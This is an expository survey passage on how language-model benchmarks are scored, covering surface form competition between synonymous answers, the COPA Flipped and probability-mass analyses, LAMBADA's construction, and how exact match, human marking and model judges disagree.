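Answers in open word-prediction tasks are much shorter than 50 tokens, so they offer fewer chances for such a slip. Variants of an answer that begin with the same tokens also do not compete until they diverge. "New York" and "New York City" both add to the probability of the token "New" and compete only after "York". "NYC" competes with both from the first token.

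### The COPA Flipped experiment

To show that competition caused the low scores they saw in multiple choice, Holtzman and colleagues ran an experiment designed to remove it. They used COPA, a test that asks which of two alternatives is the more plausible cause or effect of a statement. In their example, the statement is "The bar closed because", and the alternatives are "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". The usual method scores each alternative as a continuation of the statement, and GPT-3 wrongly gave "it was crowded" the higher probability.

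COPA Flipped puts the alternatives in the prompt, so they no longer compete with each other for probability. The model gets "It was crowded so" and "It was 3 AM so" as separate prompts, and the program scores the same continuation, "the bar closed", after each. The alternative that makes this continuation more probable counts as the model's choice. GPT-3 chose "it was 3 AM" on this version of the item.

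Holtzman and colleagues then changed "3 AM" to "3:30AM", which is just as good a reason for a bar to close. Under the usual method, the log probability fell from about −16 to about −20. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, the second wording was about 55 times less probable. In the flipped version, the log probability was about −12 for both wordings.

They repeated the comparison on the whole COPA development set with eight models, four sizes of GPT-2 and four of GPT-3. The set has 500 items, according to *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019), a study of flaws in COPA, so each item accounts for 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of plain sequence scoring.

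| Parameters | COPA | COPA Flipped | Change in points | Change in items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 61.0% | 63.2% | +2.2 | +11 |
| 350 million | 67.0% | 66.4% | −0.6 | −3 |
| 760 million | 69.8% | 70.8% | +1.0 | +5 |
| 1.6 billion | 69.0% | 73.0% | +4.0 | +20 |
| 2.7 billion | 68.4% | 68.4% | 0 | 0 |
| 6.7 billion | 75.8% | 76.8% | +1.0 | +5 |
| 13 billion | 79.2% | 79.0% | −0.2 | −1 |
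| 175 billion | 85.2% | 83.6% | −1.6 | −8 |

Holtzman and colleagues saw two results as signs that competition had been holding plain scoring back. Plain scoring does better on the flipped items, and on those items it does exactly as well as domain-conditional PMI, the corrected score they propose, which accounts for how probable each option is without the question.

The second sign, that the scoring methods agree on COPA Flipped, is not evidence of competition, because they would agree even if competition had never affected any answer. The methods differ only in how they correct for differences between continuations, for example by dividing by length or by an option's general probability. In COPA Flipped, both alternatives have the same continuation, so these corrections cancel out.

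That leaves the first sign, which is weak. Accuracy rose for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the two largest. The average change was +0.7 points, or fewer than four items. An accuracy near 70% on 500 items has a standard error of about 2 points, though the error on a difference between two versions of the same items may be smaller. Only the 4.0-point rise for the model with 1.6 billion parameters looks substantial. If competition had been the main problem, we would expect most models to improve, including the largest GPT-3 model.

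Flipping may also have hidden a real gain from removing competition, since it makes the items harder in other ways. Domain-conditional PMI should in theory pick the same alternatives in both versions, yet the largest model's accuracy with this method fell from 89.2% on COPA to 83.6% on COPA Flipped. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the more natural phrasing of the original items. If awkward phrasing lowered the accuracy of plain scoring by a similar amount, removing competition could have raised it by several points without this showing in the table.

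Flipping also removes a hint. In the original COPA, the right alternative is a little more likely than the wrong one even without the statement. The 2019 study trained RoBERTa on the alternatives alone, and it picked the right one 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was partly because when the word "a" appeared in only one of the two alternatives, that alternative was correct in 57.5% of cases. Holtzman and colleagues saw the same effect when they scored the alternatives without the statement. Accuracy was between 54.8% and 56.6% on COPA and exactly 50% on COPA Flipped. Plain scoring can therefore benefit from this hint on the original items but not on the flipped ones.

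A gain on the flipped items would not have been clear proof either, because flipping corrects for more than competition. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a statement x given an alternative y is P(y | x) × P(x) / P(y). Since P(x) is the same for both alternatives, scoring the statement amounts to dividing each alternative's probability by its general probability. This helps any rare alternative, whether or not it has synonyms. "Ouagadougou" has hardly any other forms that could take its probability, but it would still gain from the division because it is a rare string. Wiegreffe and colleagues make the general point that accuracy may rise for reasons other than reduced competition.

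The "3 AM" example has the same ambiguity. "3:30AM" is more specific and probably less common than "3 AM", so a model would give it a low probability even if nobody ever wrote "3 AM". Competition could also affect the two wordings very differently. Moving all the probability of "it was 3 AM" to "it was 3:30AM" would make the latter about 56 times more probable, while the reverse would raise "it was 3 AM" by only 2%. Together with the many other ways to say that it was late, such as "it was closing time", they might have put the right answer ahead of "it was crowded", but Holtzman and colleagues did not add up their probabilities.

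## When competition can change the verdict

Measuring surface form competition directly would require a complete answer class for every option, which testers rarely have. Wiegreffe and colleagues instead calculated an upper limit on the competition and checked whether that much could have changed the model's choice. Both steps need only the probabilities of the listed options, which sequence scoring already computes.

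### Probability mass on the options

The probability mass on the options, or PMA, is the sum of the probabilities of the listed answer strings:

PMA(𝓛, x) = Σ P(ℓ | x), summed over every option ℓ in the list 𝓛

If a model gives "whirlpool bath" 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, PMA is 0.90. The other 0.10 lies on strings that are not on the list, and any synonyms of the two options have to share that 0.10 with everything else. Competition therefore cannot be larger than the remainder:

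0 ≤ SFC(𝓛, x) ≤ 1 − PMA(𝓛, x)

Competition is the total probability of the options' answer classes minus PMA. That total cannot exceed 1, so competition is at most 1 − PMA.

PMA itself can exceed 1 if one option is a prefix of another because, as with the strings in an answer class, the probability of the shorter string already includes that of the longer one. This can happen if the options include "2" and "200" and the tokenizer splits "200" into the token "2" followed by more digits. When PMA exceeds 1, the upper limit on competition becomes negative.

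If no option is a prefix of another, the options' probabilities add up to at most 1. Options that start with different tokens cannot have more total probability than those first tokens, whose probabilities add up to at most 1. Options such as "New York" and "New Orleans" share a first token but differ in the next one, so together they cannot have more probability than "New". Treating each such group as a single shorter string and repeating the step extends the limit to all the options. The same condition applies to the synonyms.

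The problem is uncommon in practice. Wiegreffe and colleagues found an option that was a prefix of another in 24 of 1,140 questions from one dataset, 5 of 500 from a second and none of 500 from a third. Most testers could drop these questions. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of which numbers models pick when given a free choice, avoids the problem by multiplying each number's probability by the probability that the answer ends there.

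### The no-flip condition

Competition changes the verdict only if it changes which option comes out on top. The worst case for the top option is that it has no synonyms and the whole remainder consists of synonyms of the runner-up. If the runner-up would still be behind after receiving all of it, the choice is safe. Writing ℓ₁ for the most probable option and ℓ₂ for the second, competition cannot change the choice when

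1 − PMA(𝓛, x) < P(ℓ₁ | x) − P(ℓ₂ | x)

In the bath example, the remainder is 0.10 and the gap is 0.20. Even if "puddle" gained the whole remainder, it would rise only to 0.45, still below the leading option's 0.55. Whenever the remainder is smaller than the gap, adding the probabilities of each option's synonyms to its own would give the same choice as sequence scoring.

With two options, the runner-up's probability cancels out of the inequality and the condition becomes P(ℓ₁ | x) > 0.5, the same threshold that guarantees a point for the label under greedy decoding. With more options the threshold is lower, because probability on the third and lower options can't also be on the runner-up's synonyms. If four options have probabilities 0.40, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, the remainder is 0.10 and the gap between the top two is 0.15, so the choice is safe even though the top option is below 0.5.

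In case A, where the man stayed in bed, the options "tired" and "sick" have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.24. PMA is 0.54, the remainder is 0.46 and the gap is 0.06, so the condition fails. Competition did change the choice here, because "ill" and "unwell" account for 0.38 of the 0.46 remainder, and adding that to "sick" gives it 0.62 against 0.30 for "tired".

In case B, "sick" has 0.24 and "tired" has 0.20. The remainder is 0.56 and the gap is 0.04, so the condition fails by a wider margin than in case A. But sequence scoring already picks "sick", and adding the synonyms increases its lead. The condition is therefore sufficient, but not necessary, for competition to be harmless.

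### The 2023 experiments

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models available in early 2023. Three were base models, trained only to predict the next token: Meta's OPT 30B and two sizes of GPT-3, curie (about 6.7 billion parameters) and davinci (about 175 billion). The other three were also trained to follow instructions: Google's FLAN-T5 XXL, and OpenAI's davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003.

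The questions came from three multiple-choice tests: CommonsenseQA, MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) and OpenbookQA (elementary science). Each model received the questions in the cloze, hybrid and lettered formats, with 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 solved examples in the prompt.

The table shows the results on MMLU with one solved example. The first three columns give the share of questions that met the no-flip condition, and the last three give accuracy. Guessing would score 25%.

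| Model | No-flip, cloze | No-flip, hybrid | No-flip, lettered | Accuracy, cloze | Accuracy, hybrid | Accuracy, lettered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 1% | 38% | 78% | 34% | 31% | 27% |
| curie | 1% | 25% | 79% | 34% | 31% | 26% |
| davinci | 3% | 52% | 88% | 39% | 38% | 41% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 1% | 66% | 94% | 38% | 39% | 40% |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 1% | 89% | 98% | 34% | 53% | 54% |
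| text-davinci-003 | 4% | 95% | 100% | 48% | 64% | 65% |

In the cloze format, where the prompt does not show the options, the average PMA in these runs was between 2.5% and 4.9%. Almost all the probability was on other strings, so competition could have changed nearly any answer. More examples helped little. The share of cloze questions that met the condition was at most 19.6% in all 90 combinations of model, dataset and number of examples, and below 8% in 84 of them.

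Showing the options changed this, though the base models also needed a solved example. Without one, the lettered format met the condition on fewer than 4% of MMLU questions for all three base models, but on about 99% or more for FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003.

The lettered figures are less impressive than they look because the model answers "B" rather than "whirlpool bath", which removes the competition from "bathtub". The hybrid format better tests whether seeing the options makes a model use the listed wording, and its results vary much more, from 25% of questions for curie to 95% for text-davinci-003.

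Wiegreffe and colleagues separated the effects of the question and the options by also testing prompts without one or both. With neither, the models' average PMA on MMLU was 0% and their accuracy was 24.2%. The options alone raised PMA to 67.2% but accuracy only to 30.1%. Adding the question raised accuracy by another 11.9 points on average but PMA by only 3.0, so the options mainly give a model the expected wording, while the question mainly helps it find the right meaning.

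### Higher PMA without higher accuracy

Accuracy fell for OPT 30B and curie as PMA rose, whereas it should have risen if competition had been hiding much of what the models knew. On CommonsenseQA with one example, switching from the cloze format to the lettered one lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 18.4% for OPT 30B and from 52.4% to 19.6% for curie. Both models did no better than guessing, which would score 20%, even though the lettered format had ruled out any effect of competition on 55% of the questions for OPT 30B and 72% for curie.

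Wiegreffe and colleagues measured the relationship between PMA and accuracy with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a model's accuracy is always higher in settings with higher PMA and −1 if it is always lower. The correlation was 1.00 for FLAN-T5 on all three datasets and between 0.86 and 1.00 for text-davinci-003. It was negative for OPT 30B (−0.91 to −0.42) and curie (−0.88 to −0.50). For davinci and davinci-instruct-beta, it was about −0.6 on CommonsenseQA and between 0.45 and 0.84 on the other two datasets.

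These correlations are weak evidence about competition in either direction, because a new prompt format changes the difficulty of the task as well as PMA. A model that can't match an answer to its letter loses points even when there is little competition. FLAN-T5 had been trained to answer questions in such formats, and its training data included CommonsenseQA and OpenbookQA. Its higher scores when the prompt lists the options could come from that training as much as from reduced competition.

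Newer models mostly resemble FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003 on these three tests. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the cloze and lettered formats on 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families, without solved examples. Average accuracy was 63.6% with letters and 40.1% with cloze on MMLU, 73.5% and 43.9% on OpenbookQA, and 69.4% and 39.7% on CommonsenseQA.

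The result reversed on tests that ask for a natural continuation of a text. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending to a short description, the average was 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with cloze. Seeing the options can therefore raise or lower the same models' scores by about 30 points, depending on the task. Lee and colleagues think cloze does better on these tests because it is closer to training, where models continue ordinary text.

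Cloze is also still useful for small base models. Qian and colleagues compared formats by how steadily scores rose during training, how far they stood above chance and how consistently they ranked models. On models with 2 billion parameters, cloze won 76% of its pairwise comparisons and the lettered format 20%. On three models with 7 to 9 billion, cloze won 61% and the lettered format 38%. With cloze, however, testers can almost never rule out surface form competition.

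### What the rest of the probability can be

An open word-prediction task shows the model no options, so the cloze results are the closest guide to it. When the label is the only listed string, PMA equals the label's probability. In case A, this makes the upper limit on competition 0.76, twice the actual 0.38. The label is certain to win only if its probability is above 0.5, and many labels fall well short of this. In Jacobs and Grobol's study, even the words that most people chose fell well short.

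The upper limit is loose because it treats every string outside the answer choices as a possible synonym. PMA can be tiny just because the answers are long. In an example from *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, a model chose the right answer, "Genes control inherited traits in organisms", but gave it a log probability of −20.1, or about two in a billion. The runner-up was even less probable. Nearly all the probability was on other strings, as it would be for almost any six-word sentence, so we can't tell from PMA how much of it was on sentences with the same meaning.

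The rest of the probability can also be on answers to a different question. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question and then asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly. The permitted answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The researchers added up the probabilities of these answers' first tokens, which gives an upper limit on PMA.

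The median was below 0.5 for all nine models they tested with this prompt, and about 3 in a quadrillion for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. On 63 of 64 items, that model's most probable next token was A, B, C or D, because it had started to answer the quoted question, not because it was using other words for "70". When the researchers began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the median rose above 0.5 for all nine.

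Comparing the options can still be useful when PMA is tiny. In another test, Guo and colleagues had three Qwen3 models judge whether their own answers to trivia questions were correct. "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 5 in 100 million. Yet when the researchers compared only those two words, a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one about 86% of the time, against 50% for guessing. On the reader question, the same kind of rescaling did no better than chance until they changed the start of the reply.

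Instruction training does not always fix the problem either. In the number-picking study, the instruction-trained models kept for the main analysis assigned valid numbers total probabilities from 0.21 to nearly 1. One model outside that group assigned them less than 0.0001.

### Adding up the wordings

The only way to find out whether competition changed a choice is to add up the probabilities of actual synonyms. The Meta paper *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* came close. It used a language model to write up to five other wordings of every option, right and wrong, and scored each wording after a prompt with five solved examples.

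One of their examples is a clear case of competition. The correct answer to a question about ecological relationships was "parasite-host". A model with 1 billion parameters gave it a probability of about 0.015 and gave "mutualism" 0.027, so sequence scoring picked "mutualism". The four options had a combined probability of only 0.06. "Parasitism", which was not an option, had 0.61, so the model strongly preferred the right answer but was marked wrong.

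Competition could also lower the score of a wrong answer. Rewording the wrong option "Genes are able to disappear and reappear in later generations" as "Genes can skip generations" made it about 44 million times more probable, and it overtook the right answer. The model had been right partly because the wrong option was clumsily worded.

The researchers tried three ways to combine the wordings of each option. The first uses the probability of the most probable wording. The second adds up the probabilities of the wordings, which estimates the option's class probability from an incomplete list. The third averages the log probabilities of the wordings, and it scored below the listed wording on every test in the table. The table shows accuracy with the first two methods, for models that the researchers trained on English text. ARC is a set of school science questions with an easy and a challenge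 part.

| Test | Parameters | Listed wording | Best wording | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 1 billion | 72.3% | 70.5% | 71.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 3 billion | 46.9% | 48.3% | 48.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 8 billion | 54.4% | 56.7% | 57.3% |
| HellaSwag | 1 billion | 44.4% | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| HellaSwag | 3 billion | 49.4% | 46.4% | 46.6% |
| HellaSwag | 8 billion | 54.6% | 51.6% | 51.5% |

Summing the probabilities of the wordings raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points on ARC-Challenge and lowered it by about 3 points on HellaSwag. If competition mainly made models look worse than they are, accuracy should have risen on both.

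Summing the probabilities of an answer's wordings can also fix errors that using only its best wording cannot. In case A, the best wording of "sick" is "ill" at 0.28, which still loses to "tired" at 0.30, but the sum gives "sick" 0.62. On the real tests, the sum beat the best wording by less than 0.7 points. This suggests that splits like the one in case A, where no single wording is ahead, rarely decided an answer. More often, the model gave the listed wording a low probability when a more likely one existed. A list of six wordings will miss many others, though, so the full sums could differ more.

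Accuracy can change little even when many answers change. On ARC-Easy, scoring by the best wording turned 102 of the English model's answers from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong, out of 2,376 questions. For a model trained on a Spanish translation of the same text, the counts were 126 and 124. For each model, whether an answer was right depended on wording in about one question in ten.

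When the researchers reworded only the correct answers, accuracy rose by about 8 points on ARC-Easy and 14 on ARC-Challenge. When they reworded only the wrong answers, it fell by 12 to 13 points. Either test alone would be misleading, because the change in accuracy mostly reflects the advantage the reworded options get from having several chances at a high score while the others have one.

The same approach, scoring by the best wording, had modest effects on four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters. It changed accuracy by −3.3 to +1.4 points on the English tests and by −2.0 to +4.0 points on the Spanish ones. The larger Spanish gains fit the researchers' observation that translated options tend to be wordier and less natural, which means the listed string represents its answer class less well.

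## How far exact match falls short in practice

Adding up the probabilities of an answer's different wordings requires a list of those wordings and access to the model's probabilities. Most researchers who doubt exact match take the simpler approach of scoring the same model again with a more lenient rule and reporting the difference. That difference ranges from a few points to almost sixty, and surface form competition is only one of its causes.

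### Ten guesses and near misses

In Dudy and Bedrick's test, four models each scored 29 to 32 percentage points higher when allowed ten guesses, and their ranking did not change. GPT-2 rose from 35.6% to 67.8%, OpenAI's first GPT model from 29.4% to 60.9%, RoBERTa from 28.2% to 59.6% and BERT from 22.1% to 51.0%.

The extra points a model gains under top-10 scoring are weak evidence about synonyms. A top-10 score counts the label if it is among the model's ten highest-ranked words, but the words ranked above it may mean something different. For example, ten good guesses after "the dinosaur ate the" could be ten different foods.

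Dudy and Bedrick's second measure, soft-match accuracy, also gives credit for words similar to the label. To find these words, they trained a program called word2vec on the Wikipedia text. It gives each word a list of 50 numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. A prediction counts as a hit if it is the label or one of the label's k nearest neighbours by these numbers. A phone user may accept a related word if the intended one is missing.

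Accuracy rose gradually as k increased from 3 to 100, and by similar amounts for GPT-2 and GPT. At k = 100, counting near misses increased the number of distinct words each model got right at least once by 14% for GPT-2 and 11% for GPT.

Some of a model's misses are therefore close to the label, but "close" here includes many words that would be different answers. The hundred nearest neighbours of "dog" could easily include "cat". Dudy and Bedrick also suggest that a medical test might accept any drug with the same function as the right one, which could suit a typing aid but would be a poor rule for checking a prescription.

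### How LAMBADA was built

The LAMBADA benchmark tests whether a model can predict the missing last word of a passage from a novel. Paperno and colleagues dealt with synonyms before scoring, by selecting passages in which people could recover the exact word.

They began with 5,325 unpublished novels and cut out passages of at least 50 tokens plus one final sentence. They then dropped every passage where any of four simple language models gave the last word a probability of 0.00175 or more, since such words were probably easy to guess from the final sentence alone. The remaining passages went to paid readers in three steps:

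1. One reader saw the whole passage and guessed the last word. If the guess was wrong, the passage was out.
2. A second reader did the same.
3. Up to ten other readers saw only the final sentence and had three guesses each. If any of them found the word, the passage was out.

The first step removed about 85% of the more than 200,000 passages. About one in 25 passed all three steps, leaving 10,022 at an average cost of $1.24 each.

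Paperno and colleagues considered accepting synonyms from the readers but decided against it, because judging which other words fit a passage would have been hard to do consistently and too expensive at that scale.

The first two steps of LAMBADA's filter require two readers in a row to write the label, which favours words without close alternatives. If a share p of readers would write the label, the chance that both do is p². A passage passes these steps 81% of the time if 90% of readers would choose the label, but only 25% of the time if readers split evenly between "sick" and "ill". So LAMBADA should have less competition between synonyms than ordinary text, at least for human readers. Its labels also tend to have few synonyms. Names make up 48% of them, and in more than 80% of the passages the label occurs earlier in the text.

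### Format and knowledge on LAMBADA

The best language model of 2016 got 0.1% right on the task, while picking a random capitalized word from the passage got 7.3%. GPT-2 reached 52.66% in 2019, according to *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the OpenAI paper that introduced it.

OpenAI's researchers then looked at the errors and found that most were words that could continue the sentence but not end it. The input did not indicate that the sentence had only one word left. The researchers added a stop-word filter, which bars very common words such as "the" and "it" from being the answer, and accuracy rose to 63.24%. The filter did not change the model, so for about one passage in ten, GPT-2 had already ranked the label first among the remaining words but was marked wrong because it ranked a stop word higher.

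*Validating Large Language Models with ReLM* (2022), which presents a tool that restricts a model's output to a given pattern, gives an example of such an error. In one passage, a character takes a slow drag on a cigarette "without ever taking his eyes off of", and the label is "Joran". The model answered "J", the first token of the name. When it was required to produce a whole word, it answered "Joran". Requirements of this kind raised accuracy by 15 points.

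A second passage ends with "I can make it there on my own, but", and the label is "Shane". The model answered "I", which could begin a new clause. When the researchers also required that the text end after the word, the model answered "thanks", which is a sensible last word but still wrong.

A third example is closer to surface form competition. The model completed "Someone is to blame for what happened to" with "her", and a stop-word filter changed this to "Vivienne", the label. "Her" is a good last word, and if it refers to Vivienne, the model had the right person but named her in a different form. A stop-word filter can therefore fix both unfinished sentences and competing forms, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 52.66% to 63.24% came from each.

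The filter may make the test too easy, because it hints that the labels are rarely pronouns (only 0.3% are), which the human readers were not told. It also tells the model that it is guessing the last word of a sentence, but the readers knew that too, so this only puts the two on an equal footing.

OpenAI showed GPT-3 that one word was missing by putting solved examples in the prompt, each written as a passage with a blank at the end. The largest model scored 76.2% without examples and 86.4% with them. Part of the gain may come from seeing examples at all, whatever their layout.

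GPT-3's scores are also hard to compare with earlier ones. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) points out that OpenAI used a version of the dataset that keeps capital letters and normal spacing, which the official version does not. Switching to that version raised the score of a variant of Google's T5 from 6.2% to 10.7%. OpenAI also estimated that 57% of the test passages were in GPT-3's training data. A model that has memorized a passage will reproduce the author's exact word, so this overlap would raise its exact-match score without improving its understanding of stories.

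### People mark the answers again

For questions with short factual answers, researchers can ask people to mark the output. A footnote in the GPT-2 paper gives a small example. One author tried 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, under the same conditions as the model. The footnote reports 17 correct answers, then adds that he "actually only got 14 right" but "should have gotten those other 3".

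Kamalloo and colleagues had annotators judge answers from 12 systems to 301 questions from the same set. Ten of the systems look up passages in Wikipedia before answering. The other two are OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with and without 64 solved examples in the prompt. The annotators could use a search engine, and they did not know which system had given an answer or whether the answer was the label itself. The table shows some of the results.

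| System | Exact match | Human marking | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, no examples | 12.6% | 71.4% | +58.8 |
| text-davinci-003, 64 examples | 33.9% | 75.8% | +41.9 |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% | +12.9 |
| R2-D2 | 52.8% | 71.4% | +18.6 |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% | +19.9 |

Human marking raised scores by an average of 24 points across all 12 systems and also changed their order. EMDR² had the highest exact-match score, but text-davinci-003 with examples was the best by human marking. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree (from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order), was only 0.23 between exact match and human marking.

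In the two rows for text-davinci-003, adding 64 examples raised the exact-match score by 21.3 points but the human-judged score by only 4.4. The examples mostly taught the model to change the format of its answers, such as giving "1995" instead of "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995", and added little knowledge.

Kamalloo and colleagues also used a dataset whose labels are patterns instead of single strings, so that one label can cover several spellings or date formats. On its 444 questions, pattern matching scored systems 9.9 points lower on average than human marking did, and it ranked them in the same order except for the two versions of text-davinci-003. The questions differ from the first set, so the gap did not narrow from 24 points to 9.9 purely because of better labels.

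Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, marked a larger sample by hand, covering five systems' answers to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. They also scored the answers automatically, using exact match for the one system that gives short answers. For the other four, which give longer answers and include GPT-4 and Bing Chat, they counted an answer as correct if the label appeared anywhere in it.

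Even this looser rule fell short of human marking by 14.5 to 17.0 points on Natural Questions and by 7.4 to 8.1 points on TriviaQA. Wang and colleagues conclude that string matching also ranks the systems differently from how people do. Their main figures hardly support this, since the order is the same on TriviaQA and only two neighbouring systems swap places on Natural Questions.

Exact match can also distort the conclusions of experiments. In *Detrimental Contexts in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Oh and Thorne (2023) studied cases where giving a system one more passage made exact match score its answer as wrong instead of right. In 51 of the 100 cases they read, the new answer was also correct. It was another wording of the label, a second valid answer, or correct for a different date.

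### Right answers in the wrong format

Unlike these studies, *Script Fragmentation and Format* (Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues, 2025) recorded how often an answer failed purely because of its layout. The study tested ten open models on eight sets of questions, mostly multiple choice, in English and in a Bengali translation. The prompt specified a fixed answer format, and exact match gave the point only if the reply began with the right answer, so "The correct answer is (b)" scored zero even when (b) was right.

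The evaluation included two additional measures. The response error rate is the share of replies that do not begin with any valid answer, right or wrong. The judge score is the share of replies that a GPT-based judge considered equivalent to the label, regardless of layout.

On one English science test, Mistral 7B scored 4.8% by exact match and 67.8% by the judge. The scores differed because 91.4% of its replies did not begin with an option. An earlier draft of the paper had concluded that Mistral was weak in both languages, but the final version withdraws that conclusion.

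Dividing the exact-match score by the share of well-formed replies (one minus the error rate) gives how often a model was right when it followed the format. The table shows the results for all eight cases with an error rate above 10%. They are only approximate because the scores are averages over nine tests.

| Model | Language | Exact match | Format errors | Right when well-formed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
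| Mistral 7B | English | 17.0% | 73.3% | 63.7% | 62.7% |
| Mistral 7B | Bengali | 11.2% | 72.1% | 40.1% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bengali | 40.1% | 19.0% | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Bengali | 59.9% | 24.7% | 79.5% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | English | 75.0% | 14.0% | 87.2% | 90.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | Bengali | 51.5% | 21.2% | 65.4% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | English | 45.8% | 49.4% | 90.5% | 93.5% |
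| DeepSeek-R1 70B | Bengali | 63.8% | 20.0% | 79.8% | 87.9% |

The last two columns come from quite different methods, but in five of the eight cases they are within 4 points of each other. We would expect this if these models broke the format about as often on questions they could answer as on questions they couldn't.

The DeepSeek models write out their reasoning before answering, so their replies often don't start with the answer. The larger one had the highest English judge score of all ten models but one of the lowest exact-match scores.

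Exact match can also get the difference between languages wrong, since a model may break the format more often in one language than the other. For Qwen2.5 72B, English was ahead of Bengali by 29.5 points under exact match and by 8.9 under the judge. For the larger DeepSeek model, exact match put Bengali ahead by 17.9 points, while the judge put English ahead by 5.7. Where format errors were below 5% in both languages, the gaps under the two scoring methods were within 5 points of each other.

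### When the list of labels is incomplete

Kolluru, Gupta and colleagues at Amazon (2026) trained small models to read a product page and list facts such as "brand: Nike" in *Hybrid Generative-Tagging Decoding for Efficient Product Attribute-Value Extraction*. They measured precision, the share of listed facts that are right, both with exact match and by using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to judge each fact against the product page.

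| System | Exact match | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| writes out every value | 54.5% | 97.5% |
| copies values from the page | 56.1% | 97.4% |
| does both | 63.8% | 97.1% |

Part of the difference of 33 to 43 points comes from wording. For example, "5 LB (2.27 kg)" fails if the label is "5 Lb". Another part comes from true facts missing from the labels. The data contain 44,000 different attribute names, and nobody could list every true fact about every product. Kolluru and colleagues name both causes but do not say how much each contributes.

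The two marks would also lead a buyer to different decisions. Under exact match, the combined system is 9.3 points more precise than the one that writes everything out. Under the judge, it is 0.4 points less precise, which is no real difference. Copying text straight from the page tends to reproduce the label's spelling, so exact match rewards it. (The combined system is still the better one for another reason: it finds more of the facts.)

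### What the gap contains

The gap between exact-match scores and scores under more lenient grading does not measure surface form competition, because only about half of the correct answers rejected in Kamalloo and colleagues' study were rewordings of the label. If that share held for the average rise of 24 points, rewording would account for roughly 12 points.

A model can lose a point for rewording an answer even when its probability isn't split between wordings. Suppose it gives 0.95 to starting its reply with "The correct answer is" and almost nothing to starting with "b". It loses the point because its most likely way of answering is one the test doesn't accept. A reasoning model that writes two paragraphs before its answer loses the point for the same reason. Telling the model what format to use, or letting it finish and then finding the answer in the text, would fix this.

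The gap also excludes some points lost to competition. When synonyms split the probability and greedy decoding produces a wrong word, like "tired" in case A, no marker can restore the point. Competition can thus lower the score by more or less than the gap, and none of these studies examined the probabilities to find out which.

### Another model as the judge

Human marking is slow, so a language model usually marks the answers instead. Wang and colleagues use a typical prompt. They give the model the question, the list of labels and the answer, and ask it whether the answer is correct, with the instruction to "simply answer Yes or No".

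The early results were mixed. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's verdicts with human verdicts on Natural Questions, and had a second person mark a sample for comparison.

| Answers from | String matching | GPT-3.5 as judge | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR + FiD | 89.7% | 93.6% | 96.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.8% | 84.1% | 96.8% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 80.3% | 82.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4 | 82.5% | 80.9% | 96.6% |
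| Bing Chat | 82.3% | 69.5% | 95.5% |

The judge did well on short answers and badly on long ones. It was no better than string matching overall, and much worse on Bing Chat, whose answers included a lot of extra information. The judge scored Bing Chat at 54.1%, while people scored it at 79.9%.

The judging model's agreement with people also depended on its instructions. Asking it to reason step by step raised agreement to 80.4% on Bing Chat's answers but lowered agreement to 90.2% on the short answers. Asking it to give reasons for its verdict made its judgments worse on all five systems.

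Kamalloo and colleagues used three judges and found errors in both directions. The judges were text-davinci-003, GPT-4 and BEM, a smaller model that Bulian and colleagues had trained on human judgements of whether two answers are equivalent. Exact match had rejected 493 correct answers. Of these, text-davinci-003 also rejected 149, GPT-4 rejected 137 and BEM rejected 217.

The judges also accepted wrong answers. People had rejected 86 of the answers that text-davinci-003 gave without examples. Of these, text-davinci-003 itself accepted 30 when used as a judge, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9. Many of the wrongly accepted answers were long and contained made-up details. These errors were enough to reverse the ranking of text-davinci-003 with and without examples. People accepted 75.8% of its answers with examples and 71.4% without, while text-davinci-003 as judge accepted 67.8% with examples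 and 77.1% without.

Two language models judging the same answers can disagree widely. Oh and Thorne had a system answer 1,752 questions, and it scored 52.0% by exact match. Its score rose to 77.6% with GPT-3.5 as the judge, but only to 60.9% with Claude 2. The 16.7 points between the two judges are almost twice the 8.9 points that Claude 2 added to the exact-match score. Nobody marked these answers by hand, so we can't tell which judge was closer to the true accuracy.

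Newer judges can be much better. In the product study, GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with people on 99.04% of 4,795 facts. This task is easier than judging answers to open questions, because the judge can check each fact against the page. The agreement rate is also a little inflated, because about 97% of the facts were right and a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with people about 97% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.867 out of a maximum of 1.

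A judge this good can reliably tell a score of 97% from one of 55%, but it is less useful for telling 97.5% from 97.1%, because its verdicts differ from people's on about 1% of the facts.

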